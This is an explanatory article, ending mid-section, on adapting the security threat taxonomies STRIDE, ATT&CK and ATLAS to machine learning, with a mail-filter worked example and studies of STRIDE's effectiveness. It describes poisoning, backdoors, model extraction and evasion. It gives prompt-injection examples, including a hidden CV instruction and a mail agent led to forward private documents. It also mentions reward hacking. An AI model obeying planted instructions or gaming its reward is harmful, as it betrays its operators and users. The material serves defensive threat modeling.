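# STRIDE, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and MITRE ATLAS: extending security threat taxonomies to machine learning

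## Threat taxonomies and the attacks they are meant to sort

A threat taxonomy is a fixed set of categories that security teams use to sort the ways someone could attack a system. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a much larger taxonomy that catalogues what attackers have done inside computer networks.

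STRIDE and ATT&CK were designed for ordinary software and office networks. Machine learning systems are different because their behaviour comes from patterns in data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Microsoft, MITRE and others have tried to extend the two schemes to such systems since 2019, when Microsoft published guidance that builds on STRIDE. In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and partners released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine learning in the style of ATT&CK. MITRE replaced it in June 2021 with a knowledge base called ATLAS.

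### Threat modeling, and why teams work from a list

Threat modeling is a structured review, usually at design time, in which a team asks how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduced it to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about that, and whether it did the job well enough. A taxonomy helps a team answer the second question.

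A team can try to answer that question without a taxonomy. In *The Trouble with Threat Modeling*, written while he worked on the practice at Microsoft, Adam Shostack relays his colleague Larry Osterman's memory of early sessions in which people sat in a room and wondered what the bad guys might do. Osterman thought this was far better than doing nothing, and he was probably right. But brainstorming attacks takes an unusual way of thinking, and Microsoft wanted every developer and program manager to take part, since they knew what the code did. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack guessed that most of them had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. The advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them. To show security experts the difficulty, he would challenge them to think like a professional chef. Brainstormers also could not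 tell when they had finished, because nobody had told them how many threats to look for. Even among experts, Shostack saw problems with completeness and repeatability.

A fixed list deals with most of this. The team goes through the same categories for every part of the system, a second team can repeat the exercise, and nobody needs a talent for thinking like an attacker. Shostack + Associates, the consultancy he later ran, says that most threats are not very interesting, and that people find them if they know what to look for and have something to remind them. Teams can also combine a list with brainstorming. In a short recipe in Microsoft's *Security Briefs*, the team brainstorms first and turns to STRIDE when it gets stuck.

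The drawback is that a list steers attention towards whatever its makers put on it. Shostack did not claim that Microsoft's list would suit everyone, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. Privacy researchers did so with LINDDUN, which keeps STRIDE's structure but uses privacy categories such as linkability and identifiability. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), a preprint that proposes a threat modeling method for cloud-based organisations, concludes from LINDDUN that a threat model is strongest when its taxonomy matches the kind of risk at hand, and that the categories contribute more to the analysis than the diagrams do. If that is right, a team that applies STRIDE to a machine learning system without changing the categories should check whether they fit the system's risks.

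### Planned systems and observed intruders

STRIDE and ATT&CK come from different traditions. With STRIDE, a team starts from a diagram of a system it may not have built yet and asks what could go wrong with each part. For a planned web shop, the team might ask whether someone could log in as another customer or change the prices in the database. These questions are sensible even if nobody has ever attacked a web shop, and the team asking them can still change the design.

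ATT&CK instead starts with intruders and what they have done at each stage of an attack. Its main readers are analysts who watch a running network for intrusions and respond to them. MITRE presents ATT&CK as a foundation for threat models, among other things, and a designer can certainly read it for ideas. Beyer therefore goes a little too far in ruling it out as a design-time method on the grounds that it describes how known adversaries operate against deployed systems but not what a particular system must protect. Still, a designer who works only from past intrusions will miss attacks that nobody has yet tried or reported.

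Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, draw a similar distinction for companies that build advanced AI. In what they call a lifecycle approach, developers build security into each stage of development. In a threat-based approach, they compile the methods of malicious actors from real-world evidence and from what research suggests is possible. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues argue that the lifecycle approach takes too little account of what outsiders are doing and that the threat-based approach covers only adversaries, so they recommend using both.

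### How ATT&CK is laid out

ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques and Common Knowledge) began as a by-product of an experiment at MITRE. Blake Strom, a MITRE engineer, told GCN's *MITRE's ATT&CK finds a home in the cybersecurity community* (2017) that MITRE wanted better ways to detect adversaries already inside a network, and needed realistic scenarios to test its sensors. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE set up a research environment called FMX in 2010, in a live, heavily monitored part of its corporate network. One team imitated known attackers there while another tried to catch them. Both teams needed a list of attacker behaviour, the first to write its scenarios and the second to measure how much of that behaviour it could detect. MITRE wrote the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, mostly for Windows networks, and published it in May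 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

The catalogue has grown a good deal since. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20, released on October 13, the part that covers company networks now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. In version 19, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", so older documents have a column that the current matrix lacks.

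Three terms carry the whole scheme:

- A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and it forms a column of the matrix. Strom and colleagues call it the "why".
- A technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and it forms a cell. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the same behaviour. A technique can sit in more than one column if attackers use it for more than one purpose.
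- A procedure is the specific way in which some attacker carried out a technique.

One technique under the tactic Credential Access, which means stealing account names and passwords, is OS Credential Dumping. One of its sub-techniques is to read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles log-ins. As an example of a procedure, Strom and colleagues describe the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to get into LSASS and scrape its memory.

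An ordinary intrusion shows how the columns work. MITRE's catalogue entry *C0015* (2022) covers a five-day ransomware attack from August 2021. It lists techniques without their columns, but they are easy to place using MITRE's one-line definitions of the tactics. The credential theft in the table comes from The DFIR Report's *CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* (2021), which appears to describe the same attack.

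| Tactic | What the intruders did |
|---|---|
| Resource Development | Obtained Conti ransomware and Cobalt Strike, an intrusion-testing tool that criminals also use |
| Initial Access | Probably emailed a booby-trapped attachment to the victims |
| Execution | Relied on users to enable macros in a malicious Word document |
| Stealth | Gave a program file a name ending in .jpg so that it would pass for a picture |
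| Credential Access | Copied the memory of LSASS with a tool called Process Hacker |
| Discovery | Ran a standard Windows command that lists a network's administrators |
| Lateral Movement | Used Windows' remote desktop feature to reach particular machines |
| Collection | Gathered files from shared network drives |
| Command and Control | Installed AnyDesk, a commercial remote-access program |
| Exfiltration | Copied the files to the cloud storage site MEGA |
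| Impact | Encrypted the network with Conti |

The columns follow the order of an attack only roughly. After the encryption, the intruders listed files on several machines to check that it had worked, so they returned to Discovery after reaching Impact. The table also shows how much the catalogue depends on who writes up an incident. MITRE's entry includes Process Hacker among the tools the intruders obtained, but it does not list credential dumping as a technique.

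Much of what the intruders did also happens in ordinary work. Administrators list administrator accounts, and employees use remote desktops. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are in a network, so it belongs in the catalogue, but support staff run it all the time, and an alert for every use would overwhelm the analysts. Strom and colleagues also warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist to complete, and call full coverage of its techniques unrealistic.

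### Where attacks on machine learning strike

A machine learning system can be described as a sequence of five parts. For an email filter, developers first collect data, in this case a large set of messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate. During training, a program adjusts millions of numbers until they separate the two kinds of message well. The developers store those numbers in a file, which is the model. A query interface accepts a new message, runs it through the model and returns a verdict, often with a confidence score. Finally, an application uses the verdict to move the message to the inbox or the junk folder.

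Data from an AI system's operation often feeds back into its training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment, and assumes that data flows from the second back to the first. This matters for security because someone who only uses the system can then influence its training data.

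Attacks on the first two links are called *poisoning*. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the trained model misbehaves. Spammers who open thousands of accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate are poisoning the filter. A well-known case is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, which used machine learning to adjust its replies. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, a coordinated group of users got it to tweet offensive material within 24 hours.

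A *backdoor* is a hidden rule in a model that has no effect until a trigger appears, and poisoning is a common way to plant one. For example, the filter could pass every test but let through any message containing one odd phrase known to the attacker. An attacker can also leave the data alone and either tamper with the third link, the stored model, or publish an altered model for others to download.

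An attacker at the query interface leaves the model unchanged and works with its inputs and outputs. *Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained model gives the output the attacker wants, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter accepts it. (This is narrower than ATT&CK's old "Defense Evasion", which covered any way of avoiding a network's defences.) *Model extraction*, which some frameworks call model stealing, means rebuilding a model by querying it. For example, the attacker sends the filter many messages, records the verdicts and trains a copy on them. Extraction can then help with evasion. Dark Reading describes a 2019 demonstration in which two researchers attacked Proofpoint's email security system and built a copy of it, on which an attacker could test messages until they would get past the real product.

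Two further attacks at the same link extract information about the training data. In *model inversion* the attacker recovers features of that data from the model's outputs. If a face-recognition model returns a confidence score for each name, an attacker can start from a blank image and keep every change that raises one person's score, until the image roughly resembles that person's face. In *membership inference* the attacker finds out whether a given record was in the training data. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they trained on, so someone who holds a patient's record can submit it to a hospital's model trained on data from a study and guess from the score whether the patient took part.

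*Prompt injection* targets the last link, the application, in systems built on language models, which are models trained to produce text. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of its operator's instructions. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells the model screening applications to rank theirs first. The attack can do more harm against an *AI agent*, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a browser or an email account. If an agent that sorts someone's mail follows an instruction in an incoming message, it can forward private documents to the sender.

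These attacks come up most often, but the list is not complete. Kiribuchi and colleagues count eleven major types, including energy-latency attacks, which use specially crafted inputs to increase the computation a system has to do.

### Permitted access and nothing to patch

Some attacks on machine learning begin with an ordinary security failure. Dark Reading mentions an intruder who got into part of the infrastructure of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, through a configuration mistake and could then have polluted its dataset. Existing methods handle such a case well enough, because it stems from a human error that someone can correct.

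Many of the others involve no such error. A customer who extracts a model sends the kind of queries that the service sells. A spammer who evades a filter sends an email, which anyone may do. The users who corrupted the chatbot Tay did so by talking to it, which was its intended use. The code does what its programmers intended, so there may be no faulty line to patch. The weakness lies in what the model learned, or in the information its answers carry. Defenders can retrain the model, limit the number of queries or screen the training data, but these measures make an attack harder or more expensive rather than removing a defect.

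STRIDE is an awkward fit for attacks that use only permitted actions. Shostack wrote that Microsoft's list focused on the issues for which Microsoft issues updates, in other words on flaws that a company can patch. Beyer complains that STRIDE's categories leave out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised. He has malicious administrators and deceived employees in mind, but his objection also applies to machine learning. A team looking for elevation of privilege checks whether someone can do something without permission, and every query in a model extraction is permitted.

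ATT&CK is in a somewhat better position because MITRE never limited it to coding errors. The intruders of August 2021 got in through an attachment and a user's click, then relied heavily on legitimate tools. But they had no right to be on that network, and an analyst who noticed them could remove them for that reason alone. The customer who extracts a model has a paid account, so the analyst has to decide from the pattern of queries whether it is an attack or just heavy use.

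## How STRIDE finds threats in ordinary software

STRIDE began as advice to Microsoft's product teams, which were building Windows NT, Office and Exchange in the late 1990s. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended that every team use six categories to look for threats while designing a product. The memo appeared in Interface, an internal Microsoft journal, and according to *20 Years of STRIDE*, outsiders could not read it for over a decade.

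Kohnfelder and Garg distinguish between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any event that could harm the system, whether or not anyone intends it. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the event possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit that weakness. For example, strangers reading a customer file is a threat, and the missing access check that would let them read it is a vulnerability. A team looks for threats in the design and for vulnerabilities once there is an implementation.

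Microsoft later built STRIDE into its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of processes for all its products with significant security or privacy risks. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) traces the SDL to the Trustworthy Computing initiative, which Bill Gates announced in an email in January 2002. Some early versions of the threat modeling procedure had as many as eleven steps, and Shostack thought at least one common step was almost certainly too difficult for non-experts. By 2008 Microsoft had cut the procedure to four steps: draw a diagram, list the threats, choose mitigations and check the result.

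### Six categories and the properties they violate

Each category of threat violates a property that a secure system should have. The table follows *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), which Microsoft used to teach the method.

| Category | Property violated | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A website poses as microsoft.com |
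| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone alters a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | A user denies having sent an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | A company's customer list appears on a website |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | An attacker crashes a website |
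| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | A user with limited rights becomes an administrator |

The categories overlap. Kohnfelder and Garg point out that an intruder who tampers with a security log can then deny what he did, and that elevation of privilege makes tampering possible. According to eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?*, David LeBlanc, who wrote about STRIDE in the book *Writing Secure Code*, conceded in 2007 that it was not a rigorous classification but still found it useful for focusing a debate about what to do. His view seems right for a team that only wants to find problems, because two people who file the same threat under different letters have still found it.

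STRIDE's inventors, Kohnfelder and Garg, had already acknowledged the gap that Beyer complains about. In 1999 they also listed threats that they did not expect software alone to solve. One was an administrator who turns rogue, and they said Microsoft could do very little about that. Another was "trust abuse", in which a program from a trusted supplier sends a user's data home without asking.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

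The team first draws a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are things outside the team's control, such as people and other companies' systems. Processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows carry information between the other elements. The team then adds trust boundaries, usually as dotted lines, between elements with different levels of privilege. According to Shostack, a typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, depending mostly on the number of boundaries and the detail needed to show what crossed them.

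Next the team goes through the elements one at a time and considers the categories that apply to that type of element, a method called *STRIDE per element*.

| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | Only for logs | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

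Logs are an exception among data stores because an attacker may delete them to hide an attack. The rest of the chart comes from an unpublished analysis by two Microsoft engineers, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, who looked at flaws in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and at cases handled by Microsoft's security response centre. An empty cell therefore means that Microsoft tended not to see that threat, not that it cannot happen. Shostack remarked that information disclosure by an external entity, which has an empty cell, sounds like a good description of some privacy problems.

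"Tampering with a data flow" is still rather abstract, so Microsoft's handbook breaks such combinations into more concrete threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the handbook's twelve "threat trees". Each branch ends in a specific threat, which the team keeps or discards based on its assumptions. If the team assumes that network connections are unencrypted, for instance, it discards threats that exploit weak encryption.

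In the other variant, *STRIDE per interaction*, the team looks at pairs of elements and the data that passes between them. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) uses the example of a household sensor that sends readings to a gateway. Someone who examines the sensor alone will ask whether an attacker could impersonate it, while someone who examines the exchange may also notice that, without a log, the gateway could deny having received the readings.

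Once the team has identified a threat, its category suggests a type of defence. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) gives the example of information disclosure, which calls for confidentiality measures such as access control or encryption. Under the SDL, the best option is to redesign the product to remove the threat, followed by using a standard defence, inventing a new one (with caution), and finally accepting the risk if company policy allows it. In the last step, the team checks that the diagram still matches the finished code and that every threat has a mitigation.

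### DREAD, and why Microsoft gave it up

STRIDE does not rank the threats it finds. Microsoft's early method for ranking them was DREAD, a scoring scheme named after its five factors: damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DREAD Threat Modeling* explains that the team scores a threat from 0 to 10 on each factor and adds up the scores, for a maximum of 50.

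Suppose two analysts score the threat that spammers will mark their own messages as legitimate to mislead a mail filter. Both give 9 for reproducibility and 9 for exploitability, since anyone can click a button repeatedly. One expects a few extra advertisements in a few inboxes and thinks most spammers will not bother to try, so she gives 3 for damage, 4 for affected users and 5 for discoverability, a total of 30. The other expects fraudulent invoices to reach the whole company and thinks the trick is obvious, so he gives 8, 9 and 10, a total of 45. Neither has made a mistake, but a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell what they disagree about.

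Shostack objected that DREAD added numbers without defining their scales, which made a judgement look like a calculation. The Wisconsin text describes what some of the scores mean, which helps a little, but the analysts would still have to agree on what the spammers will do. Beyer also says DREAD was withdrawn because it was subjective. *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls for a rating system that gives consistent results across raters and reduces argument about bugs. It favours a "bug bar", a standard that sets the severity of each kind of flaw in advance, and half-jokingly attributes DREAD's survival to its name.

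### A mail filter, element by element

Suppose a company filters spam for its customers' staff. Outside senders' messages go to a scoring service, which delivers them to users with a verdict. Users can mark a message as spam or legitimate. A report handler writes these reports to a training store, and every night a training job uses them to produce a new model file, which the scoring service loads. The company also sells API access to the scoring service, so other firms' programs can submit a message and get back a score.

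The diagram has three external entities, three processes, two data stores and nine data flows. One trust boundary separates the company from everyone outside it. A second separates the machines that handle mail from those that train the model, and reports and finished models cross it in opposite directions. According to the chart above, the 17 elements give 57 combinations of element and category to consider. The table shows some of the threats that a competent team with no knowledge of machine learning should find.

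| Element | Threats |
|---|---|
| Outside sender | Uses a colleague's address (S); denies having sent a message (R) |
| User | An intruder with a stolen password files reports in the user's name (S); the user denies having filed a report (R) |
| API customer | Someone submits queries with a stolen access key (S); the customer disputes the number of queries on a bill (R) |
| Scoring service | A malformed attachment crashes it (D) or makes it run the attacker's code (E) |
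| Report handler | An impostor program collects reports in its place (S); a flood of reports stalls it (D) |
| Training job | An attacker alters a software library that it loads (T); nobody can show who started a training run (R) |
| Training store | An intruder changes labels (T), reads the stored messages (I) or deletes them (D) |
| Model file | An intruder substitutes a model with a backdoor (T), copies the file (I) or deletes it (D) |
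| Data flows | Someone on the network alters reports (T) or reads mail in transit (I); a flood of queries blocks the API (D) |

Several of these are attacks on machine learning. An intruder who relabels messages in the training store is poisoning the filter, and one who copies the model file has stolen the model without having to extract it through queries. The team finds both because they look like attacks on any other database or file. The usual defences also work, such as restricting who can write to the store, logging every change and signing the model file.

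False user reports are harder to find. A spammer opens a real account with one of the company's customers and marks his own messages as legitimate. He has impersonated nobody, his report arrives unaltered, and the report handler works correctly. When the team considers tampering with the training store, it will probably check who has write access and see that only the report handler does. An analyst who has heard of poisoning will object that every user can write to the store through the handler. She can cite the 1999 memo, in which Kohnfelder and Garg count causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly as tampering. The attack therefore fits the tampering category, but the team needs to know about the attack to put it there. The per-interaction variant does not help much, because it directs the analyst to spoofing and repudiation when an external entity sends input to a process.

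Model extraction through the API is similar. The customer has paid for every score, so only an analyst who already knows the attack will list it under information disclosure. Microsoft's 2019 machine learning guidance provides prompts for such cases.

A reworded spam message that passes the filter fits none of the STRIDE categories well. The sender uses his own address, so this is not spoofing. He has every right to reword his own message, so the change is hard to call tampering. He gains no privilege, since anyone may send mail to these users. Stretching elevation of privilege to cover a message that reaches an inbox where it does not belong would make every failure of a filter count.

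A practitioner had the same difficulty with a real system. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, applied unmodified STRIDE to Husky AI, a program the blogger had built to recognise photographs of huskies. Microsoft's threat modeling tool generated 96 threats from his diagram. He easily mapped most attacks on machine learning to the STRIDE categories, but had trouble with altered images that fool the classifier, which he called spoofing in the main text and tampering in the appendix. He evidently already knew of the attack of uploading mislabelled images, because he listed it "for completeness" even though Husky AI did not learn from uploads.

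The category a team assigns to a threat matters because it guides the choice of defence. Spoofing calls for authentication and tampering for integrity checks, but a reworded spam message can come from a verified sender and arrive unaltered, so neither defence would stop it. The defence proposed for Husky AI was to limit the rate of queries, which makes sense against an attacker who has to try many images, but neither category suggests it. Later variants of STRIDE redefine the categories partly for this reason.

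### What teams find in experiments

For most of STRIDE's history, Microsoft published no figures on how well it worked, and nobody outside the company knew. Scandariato and colleagues were the first to try to measure this, in a study of 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed all or part of a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts marked their reports.

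The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and overlooked 39. This means 81% of the threats it reported were correct (its precision), but it found only 36% of the threats that existed (its recall). Finding a correct threat took 33 minutes on average, or about twice that with write-up time included, and teams that spent longer did not find more. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

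Most students thought the method was fairly easy, and they did not realise how much they had missed. They overlooked denial of service most often, and about half of the repudiation threats they reported were wrong. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with log-ins and access controls, with slightly lower precision and recall. These teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four assumed that the system would be able to identify its users. Afterwards, they considered how customers could tell the real service from a fake and when a log-in session should expire. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the change in their requirements is some evidence that STRIDE is useful even to people who miss most of the threats.

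In calculating recall, the experts counted as overlooked only the applicable threats in Microsoft's threat trees, and a reported threat had to match one of the trees to count as correct. A team that had thought of a genuine attack outside the trees would have got no credit for it. The study therefore measures how thoroughly students use Microsoft's list. It doesn't measure how complete the list is, which is what matters for an attack such as false user reports.

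Tuma and Scandariato compared the two variants in an experiment with 110 master's students, randomly assigned to 27 teams. Fourteen teams worked per element and 13 per interaction, and all had four hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Recall was 62% for the per-element teams and 49% for the per-interaction teams, a statistically significant difference. The differences in speed and precision were not significant. The per-interaction teams may have had lower recall because their material was more complicated, or because they drew somewhat larger diagrams and so had more to analyse.

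In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, who had about two hours. This time the per-interaction teams did slightly better, but the difference was again not significant. A further test failed to show that the variants were equivalent, so the experiment does not settle whether they differ. It also left out recall, the only measure on which the original study had found an overall difference.

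| Study and variant | Correct threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years, per element | 1.8 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year, per element | 0.5 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 4.35 | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 3.27 | 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 2.5 | 40% | Not measured |
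| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 3.57 | 43% | Not measured |

The table does not support a ranking because the studies used different systems, team sizes, time limits and marking rules, and the earliest used an older version of STRIDE per element. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description. One team had 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones, largely because it listed categories without explaining them.

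All these participants were students, which limits the results. Most had little security experience, so professionals may find a larger share of the threats. The students also learned about the system from documents, whereas Microsoft wanted the people who had written the code to do the analysis. The comparison between variants may also not hold for professionals, since STRIDE's documentation recommends the per-element version for beginners like these students.

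Evidence from industry is limited. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed 15 practitioners at two automotive organisations. In each, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that starts from the system's valuable assets. *Finding security threats that matter* reports that both methods yielded the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE participants found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. That is mildly reassuring about the student experiments, though a study of four teams cannot show how much better experienced analysts would do.

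## Microsoft's 2019 guidance for machine learning systems

In November 2019, Microsoft published three documents on machine learning security for use alongside STRIDE: a taxonomy of the ways machine learning can fail, a guide to threat modeling, and a bug bar for rating reported flaws. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the taxonomy is for engineers and policymakers, the guide is for developers, and the bug bar is for staff who respond to security incidents.

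Microsoft's training page *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* still teaches STRIDE as the way to identify threats in the SDL, the company's development process. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists machine learning models and training data as assets, so a team that follows the ordinary procedure should at least include them in its diagram.

### Failures with and without an attacker

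Two Microsoft employees and three colleagues at Harvard wrote the taxonomy *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in two years, and the team wanted to give developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary for these attacks. They tested an early version with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Developers and lawyers often translated the new failures into familiar attacks such as data theft, so Siva Kumar and colleagues set out to stress how the new failures differed.

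"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" divides failures into two groups. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to make the system misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the underlying algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a formally correct but unsafe result without an adversary's involvement. The table lists the eleven intentional failures. In it, "perturbation" means evasion and "model stealing" means model extraction.

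| No. | Attack | What the attacker does | Property compromised | Violates access or authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation | Alters a query to get the response he wants | Integrity | No |
| 2 | Poisoning | Contaminates the training phase | Integrity | No |
| 3 | Model inversion | Recovers private features used in the model through careful queries | Confidentiality | No |
| 4 | Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
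| 5 | Model stealing | Rebuilds the model through careful queries | Confidentiality | No |
| 6 | Reprogramming | Makes the system do a task it was not built for | Integrity, availability | No |
| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain | Fools the system with a real object, such as 3D-printed eyewear | Integrity | No |
| 8 | Malicious provider recovering training data | Queries a customer's model to get at the customer's data | Confidentiality | Yes |
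| 9 | Attack on the supply chain | Compromises a model that other people download | Integrity | Yes |
| 10 | Backdoor | Trains a model for a customer and hides a trigger in it | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
| 11 | Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary software flaw, such as a buffer overflow | All three | Yes |

Most entries include a result from the research literature. In one experiment on model stealing, researchers needed 1,150 queries and less than ten minutes to recover a model that rated credit risks on BigML, a commercial prediction service. In another, on poisoning, researchers corrupted 8% of the data for a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. In an experiment on reprogramming, researchers got an image classifier to count squares, and suggested that a spammer could similarly use someone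 else's photo service to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

The guidance lists six unintentional failures. Two concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *reward hacking*, the system earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend. In *side effects*, it does damage that the reward does not account for, such as knocking over a vase when it is rewarded only for moving a box. *Distributional shift* means that conditions differ from those in training. For example, two simulated agents learned to avoid lava but failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. *Natural adversarial examples* are unaltered inputs that the model still gets wrong, and *common corruptions* are changes to the input from causes such as fog, noise or a tilted camera. *Incomplete testing* leaves out realistic conditions. For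 example, developers may prepare for an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign but not test what happens when wind blows the sign down.

In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2019) observed that many of the entries are failures of a software component, while others are failures in the process of developing it. He asked whether it was common to combine them, since a process failure may cause a component failure. Incomplete testing does look out of place, because it is something the developers failed to do and could leave any of the other five failures undiscovered. That would matter to a safety engineer who traces causes and effects, but probably less to a team that only wants reminders.

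The unintentional failures had little influence on the rest of the guidance. The threat modeling guide has numbered entries only for the eleven attacks, and the bug bar explicitly excludes accidents.

### Does the attacker break any access rule?

For readers who already know STRIDE, the most useful part of the taxonomy is the table's last column, which records whether each attack violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. Siva Kumar and colleagues answered no for the first seven attacks, because the attacker needs no special privileges and submits queries just as a legitimate user would.

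The question also has legal consequences, because hacking law depends heavily on authorisation. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether someone who tampers with a public model could be punished under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. They also ask whether a repository that fails to check its models for tampering has breached a duty of care, but they leave both questions open.

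A single yes or no per attack is too coarse, though. The summary table has a "yes" for the malicious provider, but the detailed notes add that there may be no access problem, depending on the contract. Poisoning gets a "no" because of cases like the chatbot Tay. But one poisoning example in Microsoft's threat modeling guide clearly involves an access violation, since the attacker breaks into a data supplier's website by SQL injection (inserting database commands into a web page's input).

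Adam Shostack found a similar problem with the first entry, perturbation, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). In one scenario, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image to change the model's verdict from normal to abnormal. Shostack sketched the system as he imagined it and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write to the hospital's image store to put the altered image back. He also considered altering the image to be tampering, and so a traditional misuse. He is right about the X-ray, but a spammer needs no permission to send a reworded message. Whether the attack requires a traditional misuse depends on the route the attacker takes through a particular system, so a team will get more out of the test by applying it to each route in its own diagram.

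### Training data on the wrong side of the boundary

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) turned the eleven attacks into a guide for security design reviews. It covers products built around machine learning and products that only depend on a machine learning service. Security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's skills, so the first half lists points and questions for them to discuss together. The second half describes each threat and its mitigations, mainly for the data scientists who will implement the mitigations.

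The main change concerns trust boundaries. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that the training data, and whoever provided it, are already compromised. A team drawing an ordinary data-flow diagram would tend to put the training store inside the company's boundary and ask who could break in. Under the guidance, the team also has to ask whether it would notice bad data, whether it could tell malicious entries from unusual but legitimate ones, and how it would recover. Marshall and colleagues call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, but give no count of incidents to support this. Their reasons are that there were no standard ways to detect poisoning and that developers relied on unvetted public datasets.

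Their review questions include the following, slightly shortened:

- If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?
- Are you training from user-supplied inputs?
- Can you roll back to an earlier version of the model and retrain it?
- Does your model return raw confidence scores that someone could record and duplicate?
- If your outputs are wrong but cause no error reports, how would you know?
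- What would it take to make your model deny access to legitimate users?

Several of these questions would help the team that analysed the mail filter with STRIDE alone. The team would readily find the spammer who files false reports by asking about user-supplied inputs, and the customer who copies the model by asking about confidence scores. Reworded spam is harder to address, because the question about wrong outputs would lead the team to plan how to detect it, but only the later description of perturbation attacks explains what the spammer does.

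Marshall and colleagues also want teams to consider harm to customers, including physical harm, and to list everything the model depends on. These dependencies include data suppliers and ready-made models as well as open-source code. They are particularly concerned about customers with valid access who build their own products on top of the service, such as a partner who uses a face-recognition interface to make deepfakes. They describe such access as authenticated but "inappropriate", and admit a gray area.

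### Eleven threats and their traditional parallels

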